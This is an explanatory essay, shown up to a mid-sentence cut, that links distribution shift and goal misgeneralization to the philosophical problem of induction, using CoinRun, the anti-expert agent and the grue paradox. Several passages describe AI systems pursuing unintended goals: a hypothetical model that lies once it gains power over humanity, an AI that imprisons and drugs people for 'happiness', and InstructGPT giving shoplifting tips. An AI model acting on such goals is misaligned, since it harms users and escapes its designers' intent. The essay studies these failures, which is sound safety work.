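# Out-of-distribution behavior and goal misgeneralization as problems of induction

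## Inferring behavior in use from behavior in training

Out-of-distribution behavior is the behavior of a machine-learning system in situations unlike those it was trained on. Goal misgeneralization is one form of it, in which the system stays competent in the new situations but works toward a goal that nobody intended. AI safety researchers study both because developers can train and test a system in only some of the situations it will later encounter, and must predict how it will behave in the rest. What could justify such predictions is an old question in philosophy, known as the problem of induction.

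Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Unlike valid deduction, it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Even if every loaf that looks a certain way has nourished people so far, the next one may make somebody ill. Machine learning is induction in this sense. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) observe in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that standard machine learning tasks, such as sorting inputs into classes or estimating a quantity, amount to predicting the next item of a sequence from the items so far.

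### Hume's dilemma

The Scottish philosopher David Hume published the classic statement of the problem in 1739 and again, more briefly, in 1748. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument roughly as follows.

1. To get from "all bread of this kind has nourished so far" to "the next loaf will nourish", one has to suppose that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Commentators call this supposition the uniformity of nature.
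2. A proof by pure reasoning can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction. There is no contradiction in nature changing its course tomorrow, so no such proof of uniformity exists.
3. The other option is to argue from experience: nature has been uniform up to now, so it will go on being uniform. But that is itself an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. It takes uniformity for granted, and the argument is circular.
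4. So no argument supports uniformity, and none supports the inference about the bread.

Hume attributed induction to custom, a natural instinct that he thought might err less than slow reasoning does, and he did not advise anybody to give it up. Scholars still disagree over whether he meant to deny that induction is justified or only to describe how the mind works. His argument also gives no reason to expect that the next loaf of bread will be poisonous, because that prediction goes beyond the observed cases just as much as the prediction that it will nourish.

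*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) discusses an objection to Hume that matters a good deal for machine learning, taken from the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one. An inference about bread may rest on a claim about flour and baking, and an inference about floors on a claim about detergents. These claims are local and empirical, so people can look for evidence about them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter, because the evidence for each local claim will rest on a further inductive inference with its own local assumption, so a regress replaces the circular justification. Still, an engineer can investigate a specific assumption about floors, but not the uniformity of nature.

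### What a test score supports

Building and using a learned system involves two inductive inferences that are easily confused. The first, the learner's inference, is made by a training algorithm, which goes from finite data to a rule that also covers new inputs. The second, the observer's inference, is made by people, who use the system's observed behavior to predict what it will do in situations they have not yet observed. Either can fail without the other. For example, a speech recognizer that learned from clean recordings may garble speech in a noisy room, which is a failure of the learner's inference, while an engineer who has tested it in noise correctly predicts this and keeps it out of noisy rooms. It is dangerous when both inferences fail, so that the recognizer garbles speech that everybody expects it to handle well.

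The observer's inference usually starts from a test. Developers collect inputs, each with its correct output (the label), and train the system on most of them. They then run the system on the rest and count its errors. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list conditions under which the law of large numbers makes the error rate on this test a good estimate of the error rate on new cases. The test examples must have played no part in building the system, there must be enough of them, and they must be independent draws from one distribution, meaning a fixed pattern of how often each kind of case occurs and with which correct output.

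The estimate from held-out examples is then good for further draws from the same distribution, but those examples contain no information about whether the cases that arrive in use are such draws. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the condition that all the cases come from a single distribution as "not directly testable". It can also fail when people try hard to meet it. They recount how Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, by imitating the original collection procedure. Well-known image classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, although their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were made.

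A claim about a system in use therefore includes the range of conditions it covers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of automated driving, where developers evaluate a car for particular places, roads, weather and traffic, and need more evidence to make claims about other conditions. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), a philosophy paper, similarly argues that whether a user is justified in believing a system's output depends on how reliable the system is where people use it, which is often lower than its accuracy on a curated test set.

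### Distribution shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and the situations in use. The early reference for it in AI safety is section 7 of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper dates from a time when speech recognition and game-playing programs were the field's leading examples, and the section's survey of methods is now mainly of historical interest, but its statement of the problem has lasted.

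"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers a model trained on a distribution $p_0$ and deployed on a possibly different distribution $p^*$, with plenty of labeled data from $p_0$ and little or none from $p^*$. The model should often perform well on $p^*$, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The paper warns about models that fail at both. It reports that some speech systems transcribed noisy speech badly but with high confidence. It also imagines a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that no doctor looks at the case, and an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly perceives a shortage. A safety check that is itself a learned system can also fail without warning.

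Later experiments support this worry. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports tests of classifiers that can decline to answer when their confidence is low. The classifiers were tested on increasingly corrupted images and on cancer slides from a hospital system absent from the training data. As the test data grew less like the training data, the cases the classifiers still answered were no longer the easy ones, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong".

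The main remedy that Amodei and colleagues discuss relies on an assumption called covariate shift, which *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits to the statistician Shimodaira. Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the right output. Covariate shift means that the frequency of inputs changes, so that $p^*(x)$ differs from $p_0(x)$, while the right output for each input stays the same: $p^*(y \mid x) = p_0(y \mid x)$. To see what this buys, start from the general identity behind the weighting formula in Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*:

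$$\text{error in use} = \text{average over } p_0 \text{ of } \left[ \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)} \times \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} \times \text{error on } (x, y) \right]$$

Developers can estimate the ratio of input frequencies from inputs alone. Estimating the ratio that involves $y$ requires correct outputs for inputs encountered in use, which developers mostly lack. The covariate shift assumption sets this second ratio to 1, which leaves an average over labeled training examples, each weighted by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$.

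### A cleaning robot changes buildings

The 2016 paper's running example is a cleaning robot, and invented figures for it can show how reweighting works. Suppose the robot errs on 1% of factory jobs and 20% of office jobs. Its developers train and test it mostly in factories, but its buyers use it mostly in offices.

| | Error rate | Share in training | Share in use | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
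| Factory jobs | 1% | 90% | 10% | 1/9 |
| Office jobs | 20% | 10% | 90% | 9 |

The average error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% on the training mix and 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1% in use, even though the robot's error rate on each kind of job is unchanged. A held-out test of 1,000 jobs from the training mix would put the error near 2.9%, give or take about one percentage point. A test of a million jobs from the same mix would estimate the 2.9% more precisely, but the buyers' error rate would still be 18.1%.

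The developers can correct this by reweighting the errors. Among 1,000 held-out jobs, they would expect 9 errors on the 900 factory jobs and 20 on the 100 office jobs. Counting each factory error as 1/9 of an error and each office error as 9 gives 1 + 180 = 181 errors per 1,000 jobs, or 18.1%. For this estimate, they need only know how common offices will be, not label any jobs from the new mix. They can also retrain the robot with the same weights, so that its mistakes in offices count more.

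The method becomes less reliable as the two mixes grow more different. If only one of the 1,000 held-out jobs had been in an office, that job would carry a weight of 900, and the estimate would be about 0.1% if the robot got it right and about 90% if it did not. Amodei and colleagues note that, in general, the variance of the estimate can be very large or even infinite unless $p_0$ and $p^*$ are close.

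With no offices in training, the weight is 0.9 divided by zero and there is no estimate. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a proof that no method can do better without further assumptions. For example, two worlds could have identical factories but differ in their offices, with harsh detergent right for every office floor in one world and mild detergent in the other. The factory training data are the same in both worlds, so any learning algorithm produces the same robot, and whatever it does on an office floor is wrong in one of them. In one of the worlds it must therefore err on at least half of the office jobs, which with these figures is at least 45% of all jobs in use. The proof does not show which world is the actual one, or that the robot will do badly.

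Reweighting also fails if the right action for the same input has changed. Suppose the offices in use have a new floor covering that harsh detergent ruins but that looks the same as the old one to the robot's sensors. The robot behaves as before and now errs on 60% of office jobs, so its true overall error is 54.1%. The reweighted estimate is still 18.1%, because it uses the correct outputs for the old floors.

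### The assumption that stands in for uniformity

Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption "very strong" and "untestable", and say that its untestability is the worse problem for safety because it can lead to silent failures. Testing the assumption means checking whether the right output for each input has stayed the same, which requires the right outputs for inputs encountered in use. The statisticians' survey *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that these are typically unavailable at the time of prediction.

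The equation $p^*(y \mid x) = p_0(y \mid x)$ is therefore, like the uniformity of nature in Hume's argument, the premise needed to infer from the cases people have labeled to the cases they have not. It cannot be proved, since the floors could have changed, and its having held in past buildings supports it only if we assume the next building is like them. However, it is a local premise of the kind Sober had in mind, because it concerns one robot and one task and can be true of one building and false of the next. "Untestable" is also slightly too strong outside the setting Amodei and colleagues describe. A developer who pays people to inspect 200 office jobs can learn a lot about whether the right actions have changed, though the inference from those 200 jobs to the remaining ones is again inductive.

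Distribution shift should be distinguished from Hume's problem of induction. The position paper *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) ties the two closely and cites systems whose performance collapsed after slight changes to medical images or to a game. Those collapses are evidence that particular local assumptions were false. They do not follow from Hume's argument, which applies equally to a robot that spends its whole life in the same factory.

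The 2016 paper lists several ways to rely less on the assumption of covariate shift. Developers can use partially specified models, common in econometrics, which make assumptions about only some aspects of the data. They can try to estimate a model's error from unlabeled data by assuming the errors have some structure. They can train on several distributions and hope that a model that performs well on all of them will also perform well on a new one, as one of the authors had found in speech recognition. A system that detects an unfamiliar situation can also ask a human, if there is time and it is clear what to ask. Methods for detecting such situations have multiplied since the paper was published.

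Each of these makes its own assumption. For estimating error without labels, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no single method works for every kind of shift. For example, a hypothetical clinic calls patients sick if they cough and healthy otherwise. In its old records, half the patients were sick, 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy coughed, and the rule was right 80% of the time. This winter 84% of patients cough, and nobody knows yet who is sick. If coughing and non-coughing patients are each as likely to be sick as before (covariate shift), the rule is now right 77% of the time. If instead the disease has spread but sick and healthy patients each cough at the same rate as before, 90% of patients are sick and the rule is right 88% of the time. The new records fit both assumptions equally well, so the clinic can't tell from them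 whether the rule has become more or less accurate.

### How researchers sort shifts now

When a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, the change is now called label shift. Amodei and colleagues described it in passing but mostly treated distribution shift as a single problem. Liu and colleagues criticize earlier work for doing this and sort shifts by cause. They call covariate shift "individual selection bias", one of two ways the selection of training inputs can misrepresent later ones. The other is group selection bias, in which the change lies in recognizable subgroups. The robot's move from factories to offices fits group selection bias better, though the covariate shift equation may hold for it too. Spurious correlation is a separate category, in which a non-causal link in the training data later changes. If every floor that tolerated harsh detergent in training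 was also gray, a robot may learn to choose detergent by color and then use harsh detergent on a gray office floor that can't tolerate it.

A finer vocabulary for shifts does not remove the need for an assumption about what stays stable. Zhao warns that the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that assumption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes up the 2016 discussion, points out that a difference between distributions does not establish failure, and that its importance depends on which features changed and whether safe behavior depends on them. For example, a robot that moves to offices with different wallpaper will probably be fine, even though its inputs have shifted.

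Distributional shift is harder to describe formally for systems that act or converse. According to *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the change can be in the situations an agent starts from, in what it observes, in how the world responds to its actions, or in the rewards. The agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, also helps determine which situations come next. For example, a robot that floods a corridor then has to operate in a flooded corridor. For an open-ended chatbot, it is not even clear what $p^*(x)$ would be, since later inputs depend on users' choices and on the model's own replies. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that one can always write down a probability distribution over conversations, but that doing so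 is no evidence that future conversations will follow it.

The accidents that Amodei and colleagues imagine under this heading are all misjudgments. A robot mistakes an office for a factory, or tries to wash a pet with soap because it has never encountered one. They do not consider a robot that navigates the office well and competently pursues the wrong goal.

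## Goal misgeneralization: what it is and how it was shown

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) to produce the kind of failure that the 2016 paper did not consider. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a policy so that its actions earn more reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It practiced on 100,000 computer-generated levels that differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

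The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skill carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal was wrong. In capability misgeneralization, the system instead acts incompetently in the new situation. In an example from their conference slides, the agent fails at the same game because they altered the contrast of the images it receives.

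Someone who had watched only the training levels would have seen the agent repeatedly collect the coin, and would probably have predicted that it would go for the coin anywhere. That inference would have failed, as the learner's did.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind and added a version in which the coin was invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, which suggests that it collected coins only when it happened to run into them. Langosco and colleagues' agents, however, missed the coin less often than a policy that ignores coins would have, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

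### Going right or going to the wall

In training, an agent that runs right and an agent that runs to the end wall behave alike, and both collect every coin. Running right and reaching the end wall are proxy goals, which earn nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues wanted to know which of the two better described their agent.

The training method learns both an actor, which is the policy itself, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. The researchers first checked the critic on 950 images from the game. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had sought the states the critic rated highest, the agent would have stayed at the wall or come back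 to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall.

"Go right" therefore describes the policy better than "go to the wall" does. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other descriptions may also fit, and the agent had never encountered a level with a permeable wall before this test. The result also makes it harder to say where in a system its goal is located. In *The technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes equates goal misgeneralization with a mismatch between the learned value function, which corresponds to the critic here, and the reward that a plan eventually brings. The critic in CoinRun did fail in that way, but predictions based on it would have been wrong every time about the agent's behavior at the permeable wall.

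In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent had learned to pursue color or shape. They trained it to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the only way to the gem led through the red line). This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to find lines, but correct behavior if they wanted it to find yellow things. The researchers also found proxy goals in a maze with cheese and in a game with keys and chests.

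### A definition based on goal-directed behavior

Langosco and colleagues write $R$ for the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, and $R'$ for the behavioral objective, the different reward that the agent appears to pursue. To give "appears to pursue" an exact meaning, they adopt a framework by Orseau and colleagues that compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, a record of what a system did. Under one explanation the system is an agent pursuing some reward function. Under the other it is a device that follows some fixed rule without aiming at anything. Each explanation is a weighted average over many hypotheses:

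$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ is the probability that a device with rule $d$ would produce it. The $\eta$ terms are priors, the weights on each hypothesis before observing the behavior. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average for the trajectories it produces there.

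The priors can determine which explanation is better. Suppose a robot on an empty grid of 400 squares walks ten squares to the right in a straight line and ends up at the wall. Assume an agent takes the shortest path to one of the 400 squares, each equally likely beforehand to be its target. Only one target explains the walk, so $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is 1/400. A device that picks one of four directions at random at every step would produce the same walk with probability $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million. If that is the only device considered, the goal-directed explanation is better by a factor of about 2,600. But suppose the devices also include the rule "always step right", with a prior weight of 1%. This rule is certain to produce the walk, so $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is at least 1/100, and the device explanation is better by a factor of at least four.

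The result would change again if the robot also found its way around obstacles to the same square, because "always step right" would no longer explain its behavior. This is why it matters that the CoinRun agent dodged monsters on levels it had never seen.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a grid of this size, using trajectories scripted to imitate different kinds of policy rather than trained agents. The trajectories imitating goal misgeneralization took the shortest path to where the goal used to be. Those imitating an incompetent policy wandered at random unless they happened upon the one route the policy was supposed to have memorized. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for the misgeneralizing policy and 0.0674 for the incompetent one. It was also 0.9999 for a policy that always reached the true goal, and only the reward distinguishes that policy from the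 misgeneralizing one.

The researchers had built these trajectories as clear cases, so the test shows only that the formula sorts clear cases correctly. Nobody applied the formula to the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues say that choosing a useful prior over objectives is generally hard, that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that systems of several agents do not fit the framework naturally.

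### A definition based on what the system could do

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covers any learning system, including those trained without reinforcement learning. It rests on two notions:

- A system is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a system from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little extra training.
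- A system's behavior is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if, without any tuning, one can view the behavior as doing that task well.

Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new setting, the system has the capabilities it would need for the intended goal but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to have any "desire" to pursue it. Shah and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They call their account of capability provisional.

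One of Shah and colleagues' examples is Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. They gave it ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown variables, in which the computer asks for the value of each unknown and then answers. The model behaved correctly with one or three unknowns. When the expression had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was. They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

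Shah and colleagues' definition also covers image classifiers. They cite one trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. It called an animal a wolf if there was snow and a husky if there was none, which they interpret as having the goal of detecting snow. By the same reading, a cleaning robot that chooses harsh detergent for any gray floor is pursuing the wrong goal, though one could equally say that it misjudges floors. Langosco and colleagues consider failures of capability and failures of goals difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labeled examples. They prefer reinforcement learning because capabilities there roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function.

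The definitions also differ in whether they require the system to be capable of the intended task. Suppose a CoinRun agent runs to the right end of a level in which the coin is invisible. This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the agent's reward is low and its behavior is goal-directed. It isn't under Shah and colleagues' definition, because no quick tuning would enable the agent to aim at a coin it can't see. Shah and colleagues' definition seems closer to what people mean by a wrong goal, but it is harder to check because it requires finding out what a little tuning would achieve.

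### Following the anti-expert

Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent that other researchers had built to study how agents learn from one another. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and must visit colored spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, an expert program often accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the expert, although following itself was never rewarded, and to remember the order after the expert had left.

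Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it around the obstacles from one wrong sphere to the next, accumulating penalties. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem and look for the right order itself. It did far worse than a random policy, which rarely hits many wrong spheres. This is the main reason both papers consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than incompetence.

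When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck near the top of the map.

The anti-expert case fits both definitions fairly well. The reward is low, and the goal "follow the partner" explains the agent's path much better than aimless movement would. It is less clear whether the agent could readily have done the intended task. Shah and colleagues point to its evident skill at navigating, but do not report tuning it to find the right order without a trustworthy partner.

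The flipped view is meant to fall outside both definitions, but it does so only if trivial goals don't count, because a stuck agent's behavior is consistent with the goal of staying where it is. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing examples in which the system does some "non-trivial task" nearly as well as possible. The framework of Langosco and colleagues avoids it only if the priors give enough probability to the system being a device that simply fails to move.

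### A shift that the agent causes

In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, the agent changes the environment itself, rather than the researchers changing it as in these experiments. An agent on a small grid earns a point for every tree it chops down, and new trees grow faster when more trees are left. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees standing, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is to chop sparingly when trees are scarce.

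The agent starts out so clumsy that the grid is usually full of trees, and at this stage getting better at chopping always increases its reward. Its experience therefore fits any goal from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. Once it is skilled enough, it chops down every tree and then gets almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave the last few trees alone. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never grew back after the agent had chopped them all down.

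The agent never stops learning here, so there is no separate test phase. Shah and colleagues treat everything up to a given moment as training and what follows as the new setting. Even if one calls the episode plain inexperience, it shows that a system can create a distribution shift just by becoming more competent.

### Telling a wrong goal from a wrong reward

Goal misgeneralization differs from specification gaming, in which the reward is wrong and the system scores well on it. If the CoinRun agent had been rewarded for distance covered to the right, it would have received full reward for running past the coin, and the mistake would have been in the reward. The actual agent scored badly on the reward it was trained with. Many researchers call a wrong reward a failure of outer alignment and a wrong goal learned from a correct reward a failure of inner alignment.

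The distinction is easy to apply in a game, where the reward is a few lines of code that anybody can inspect. It is harder to apply to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed tips. Shah and colleagues suspect that it was trained mostly on innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" lead to the same behavior. If so, its response would be a case of goal misgeneralization.

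However, OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training. If they would have preferred the tips to a refusal, the model did what the reward favored. One of InstructGPT's developers told Shah and colleagues, who leave the case undecided, that the ratings on such questions were probably inconsistent. The case can't be decided from the model's answer alone, because the kind of failure depends on how the raters would have judged that answer.

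### Does the name presuppose a correct generalization?

The term "misgeneralization" may suggest that the training data had a correct continuation that the system missed. Nate Soares objects to the term on related grounds in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023). He imagines two AIs that, during training, tell people jokes and buy them flowers. One aims at human happiness, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases, and once it is powerful enough it locks people in cells and fills them with opiates. The other never aimed at happiness. Its mixture of other goals happened to produce pleasant behavior until greater capabilities upset the balance between them.

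Soares thinks the word "misgeneralization" is misleading in both cases, and more so in the second. He argues that primates that invent condoms are not extending a concept of genetic fitness badly, because they were never pursuing such a concept. He also worries that people who conflate the two cases will expect smarter AIs to solve the problem by understanding what we mean by happiness, but an AI could understand this perfectly well and still pursue something else.

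Steven Byrnes replied that the word "misgeneralization" need not describe anything in the AI's own reasoning. An AI learns in some situations and acts in others, and "generalization" is a neutral name for whatever links the two. The "mis" reflects the programmer's point of view, as when someone runs a program and says it did the wrong thing. A commenter called Joe accepted that the word can be used like "misbehave" but still found it unhelpful because it suggests "too strong an idea of some natural correct generalization". He proposed "malgeneralization" for an outcome that is unwelcome without being incorrect, but worried that people would take it to mean malicious.

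Byrnes's reading is enough to defend the term, and it fits both 2022 definitions, which measure failure against an objective that the designers chose. Joe's warning still matters for how people use the term. In the maze with the yellow gem, nothing in the training data made shape the right feature and color the wrong one. A designer who calls the agent's choice a mistake is describing what they intended, which the data did not specify.

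In the same discussion, a member of Langosco's team classed the opiates as a case of a wrong reward, since an AI trained to make people happy would still be scoring well. This member called the team's own definition "flawed in many ways" but knew of none with smaller flaws. One flaw is that $R'$ is defined only on the states of the training environment, while an agent may have goals about parts of the world that aren't in that environment. Another is that the definition applies a reward function outside the situations it was used in, which is questionable. This hardly matters for CoinRun, where a coin is worth 10 points wherever it lies, but it matters a great deal for Soares's first AI. Another commenter noticed that whether that AI scores well depends on whether drugged people in cells count as happy, which rewards for jokes and flowers don't settle.

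## Why training data do not fix a single goal, and how much that proves

Rewards for jokes and flowers are consistent with many goals, and so are the training data of any other system. Some people conclude from this that good behavior in training is no reason to trust a system outside training. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Training data are finite.
2. Many rules fit them equally well.
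3. Some of those rules produce bad behavior in other situations.
4. The data give no reason to prefer the good rules to the bad ones.
5. So good behavior in training warrants no confidence in good behavior elsewhere.

Premise 2 describes underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses. It affects the learner's inference, because training could arrive at any of these rules, and the observer's, because people can't tell from a system's behavior in training which rule it follows.

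### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised the best-known example of underdetermination in the 1950s. *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2004) sets out the definitions. A thing examined before some future time *t* is "grue" if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after *t* will be blue.

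The form of their definitions gives no reason to prefer green to grue, even though grue can seem contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman showed this by adding a partner word, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before *t* and to green things otherwise. Someone who treats grue and bleen as the basic words has to define green as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so green becomes the word whose definition mentions a date.

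### Counting the rules that fit

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count how many rules fit a given set of observations. Their result is a simple form of no-free-lunch theorem. If a rule assigns one of $k$ possible outputs to each of $n$ possible inputs, there are $k^n$ possible rules. After a learner observes the right output for $m$ of the inputs, $k^{n-m}$ rules still fit. For any input not yet observed, $k^{n-m-1}$ of these rules give each possible output, so any prediction the learner makes agrees with only $1/k$ of the rules that fit its data.

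In their worked example, the inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 18, and all arithmetic is modulo 19, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. A learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is that every number goes to itself, but another rule fits too:

| Input $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
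| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ | 9 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 11 |

The added product is zero at the three observed inputs and nowhere else. At 0 it is −352, which is 9 modulo 19. There are $19^{16}$ rules, or about 288 quintillion, that fit the three observations, and about 15 quintillion of them give each of the 19 possible answers at 0.

### Arvan's argument against alignment

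The philosopher Marcus Arvan uses underdetermination to argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, is impossible. In his *Scientific American* opinion article, "AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals", he compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at exactly midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Both rules fit all the data from before that date. Arvan concludes that researchers cannot establish which rule a model has learned until it is too late, and that safety testing provides at best an "illusion" of having solved the problem.

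The date has now passed without refuting the rule. No AI gained power over humanity that midnight, so a model following the rule would have kept telling the truth. The rule's condition for lying can no longer be met, so the model is as honest as one that learned the plain rule.

Suppose instead that the rule were to tell the truth until January 1, 2026, and then lie, whether or not the model had gained any power. A model that stayed honest past that date was not following the rule. But its record still fits the same rule with 2027 in place of 2026, and the date can always be moved later. The passing of the date therefore does not refute premise 2. It also is not evidence that such rules are likely, since nobody had a reason to expect anything to happen on that date.

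The clause about power is the more serious part of Arvan's example. He points out that no language model has ever had power over humanity, so no safety test has covered that situation. We could call human control a fixed feature, meaning one that held throughout training but may not hold later. Shah and colleagues give more ordinary examples, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war. They imagine an assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurant tables whenever its user, Alice, wanted to see friends. Its goal might be to arrange meetings where Alice prefers them or to arrange them in restaurants, and the two goals would lead to different behavior only once she prefers video calls.

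Arvan proposes treating AI systems as societies treat people, using police, military and social practices to encourage good behavior and deter bad behavior. However, the evidence that deterrence works also consists of observed cases, so it fits the hypothesis that deterrence will stop working next January just as well as the hypothesis that it will continue to work. If underdetermination alone made safety tests worthless, it would make this remedy worthless too.

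### From many rules to likely failure

The argument shows that a finite set of tests cannot, by itself, guarantee good behavior everywhere. Its conclusion, that good behavior in training warrants no confidence, is much stronger. Premise 4 is only that the data don't favor the good rules, but the conclusion also requires that nothing else favors them.

Probability theory makes the gap easy to see. Suppose an observer thinks a system may be following rule $A$ or rule $B$, and that both fit the data $D$ equally well. Then Bayes' theorem gives

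$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If $A$ was a thousand times as probable as $B$ before the data, it is still a thousand times as probable afterwards. In the example with 19 numbers, if 99.9% of training runs on those three observations produced the rule $x$, then at least 99.9% of the resulting models would output 0 for the input 0. The 288 quintillion alternatives would not change this, because training would almost never produce them.

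We can estimate probabilities by counting rules only if every rule is equally probable. The computer scientist David Wolpert made an assumption of this kind when he argued in the 1990s that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate his reasoning with a person who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. The oatmeal is either tasty or not each morning, so there are eight possible histories. Any method of prediction is right on all three mornings in one history, on two mornings in three histories, on one morning in three histories, and on no morning in one history. If all eight histories are equally probable, every method will be wrong half the time on average.

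But if all eight histories are equally probable, then after two tasty mornings the chance of a third is still 50%. The assumption of equal probability already implies that the past has no bearing on the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert needed to justify this assumption and did not. They keep a weaker no-free-lunch result that doesn't require it. For any method that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning algorithm choose one rule over another that fits the training data equally well.

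Whether the argument's conclusion holds for a particular AI system thus depends on the system's inductive bias. Shah and colleagues expect that inductive biases will typically make either the intended goal or the unintended one much more likely. They add that knowing both goals are possible is not enough to predict which one training will produce.

### Simplicity can favor the proxy

A common reason for optimism is that neural networks seem to learn simple rules more readily than complex ones. Ebtekar and colleagues review some of the evidence, including a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a wide network with randomly chosen parameters is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. A random search for parameters that fit the data will therefore tend to find such a function. It is still unknown whether this bias extends to everything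 a short program can do, or how it affects practical training methods.

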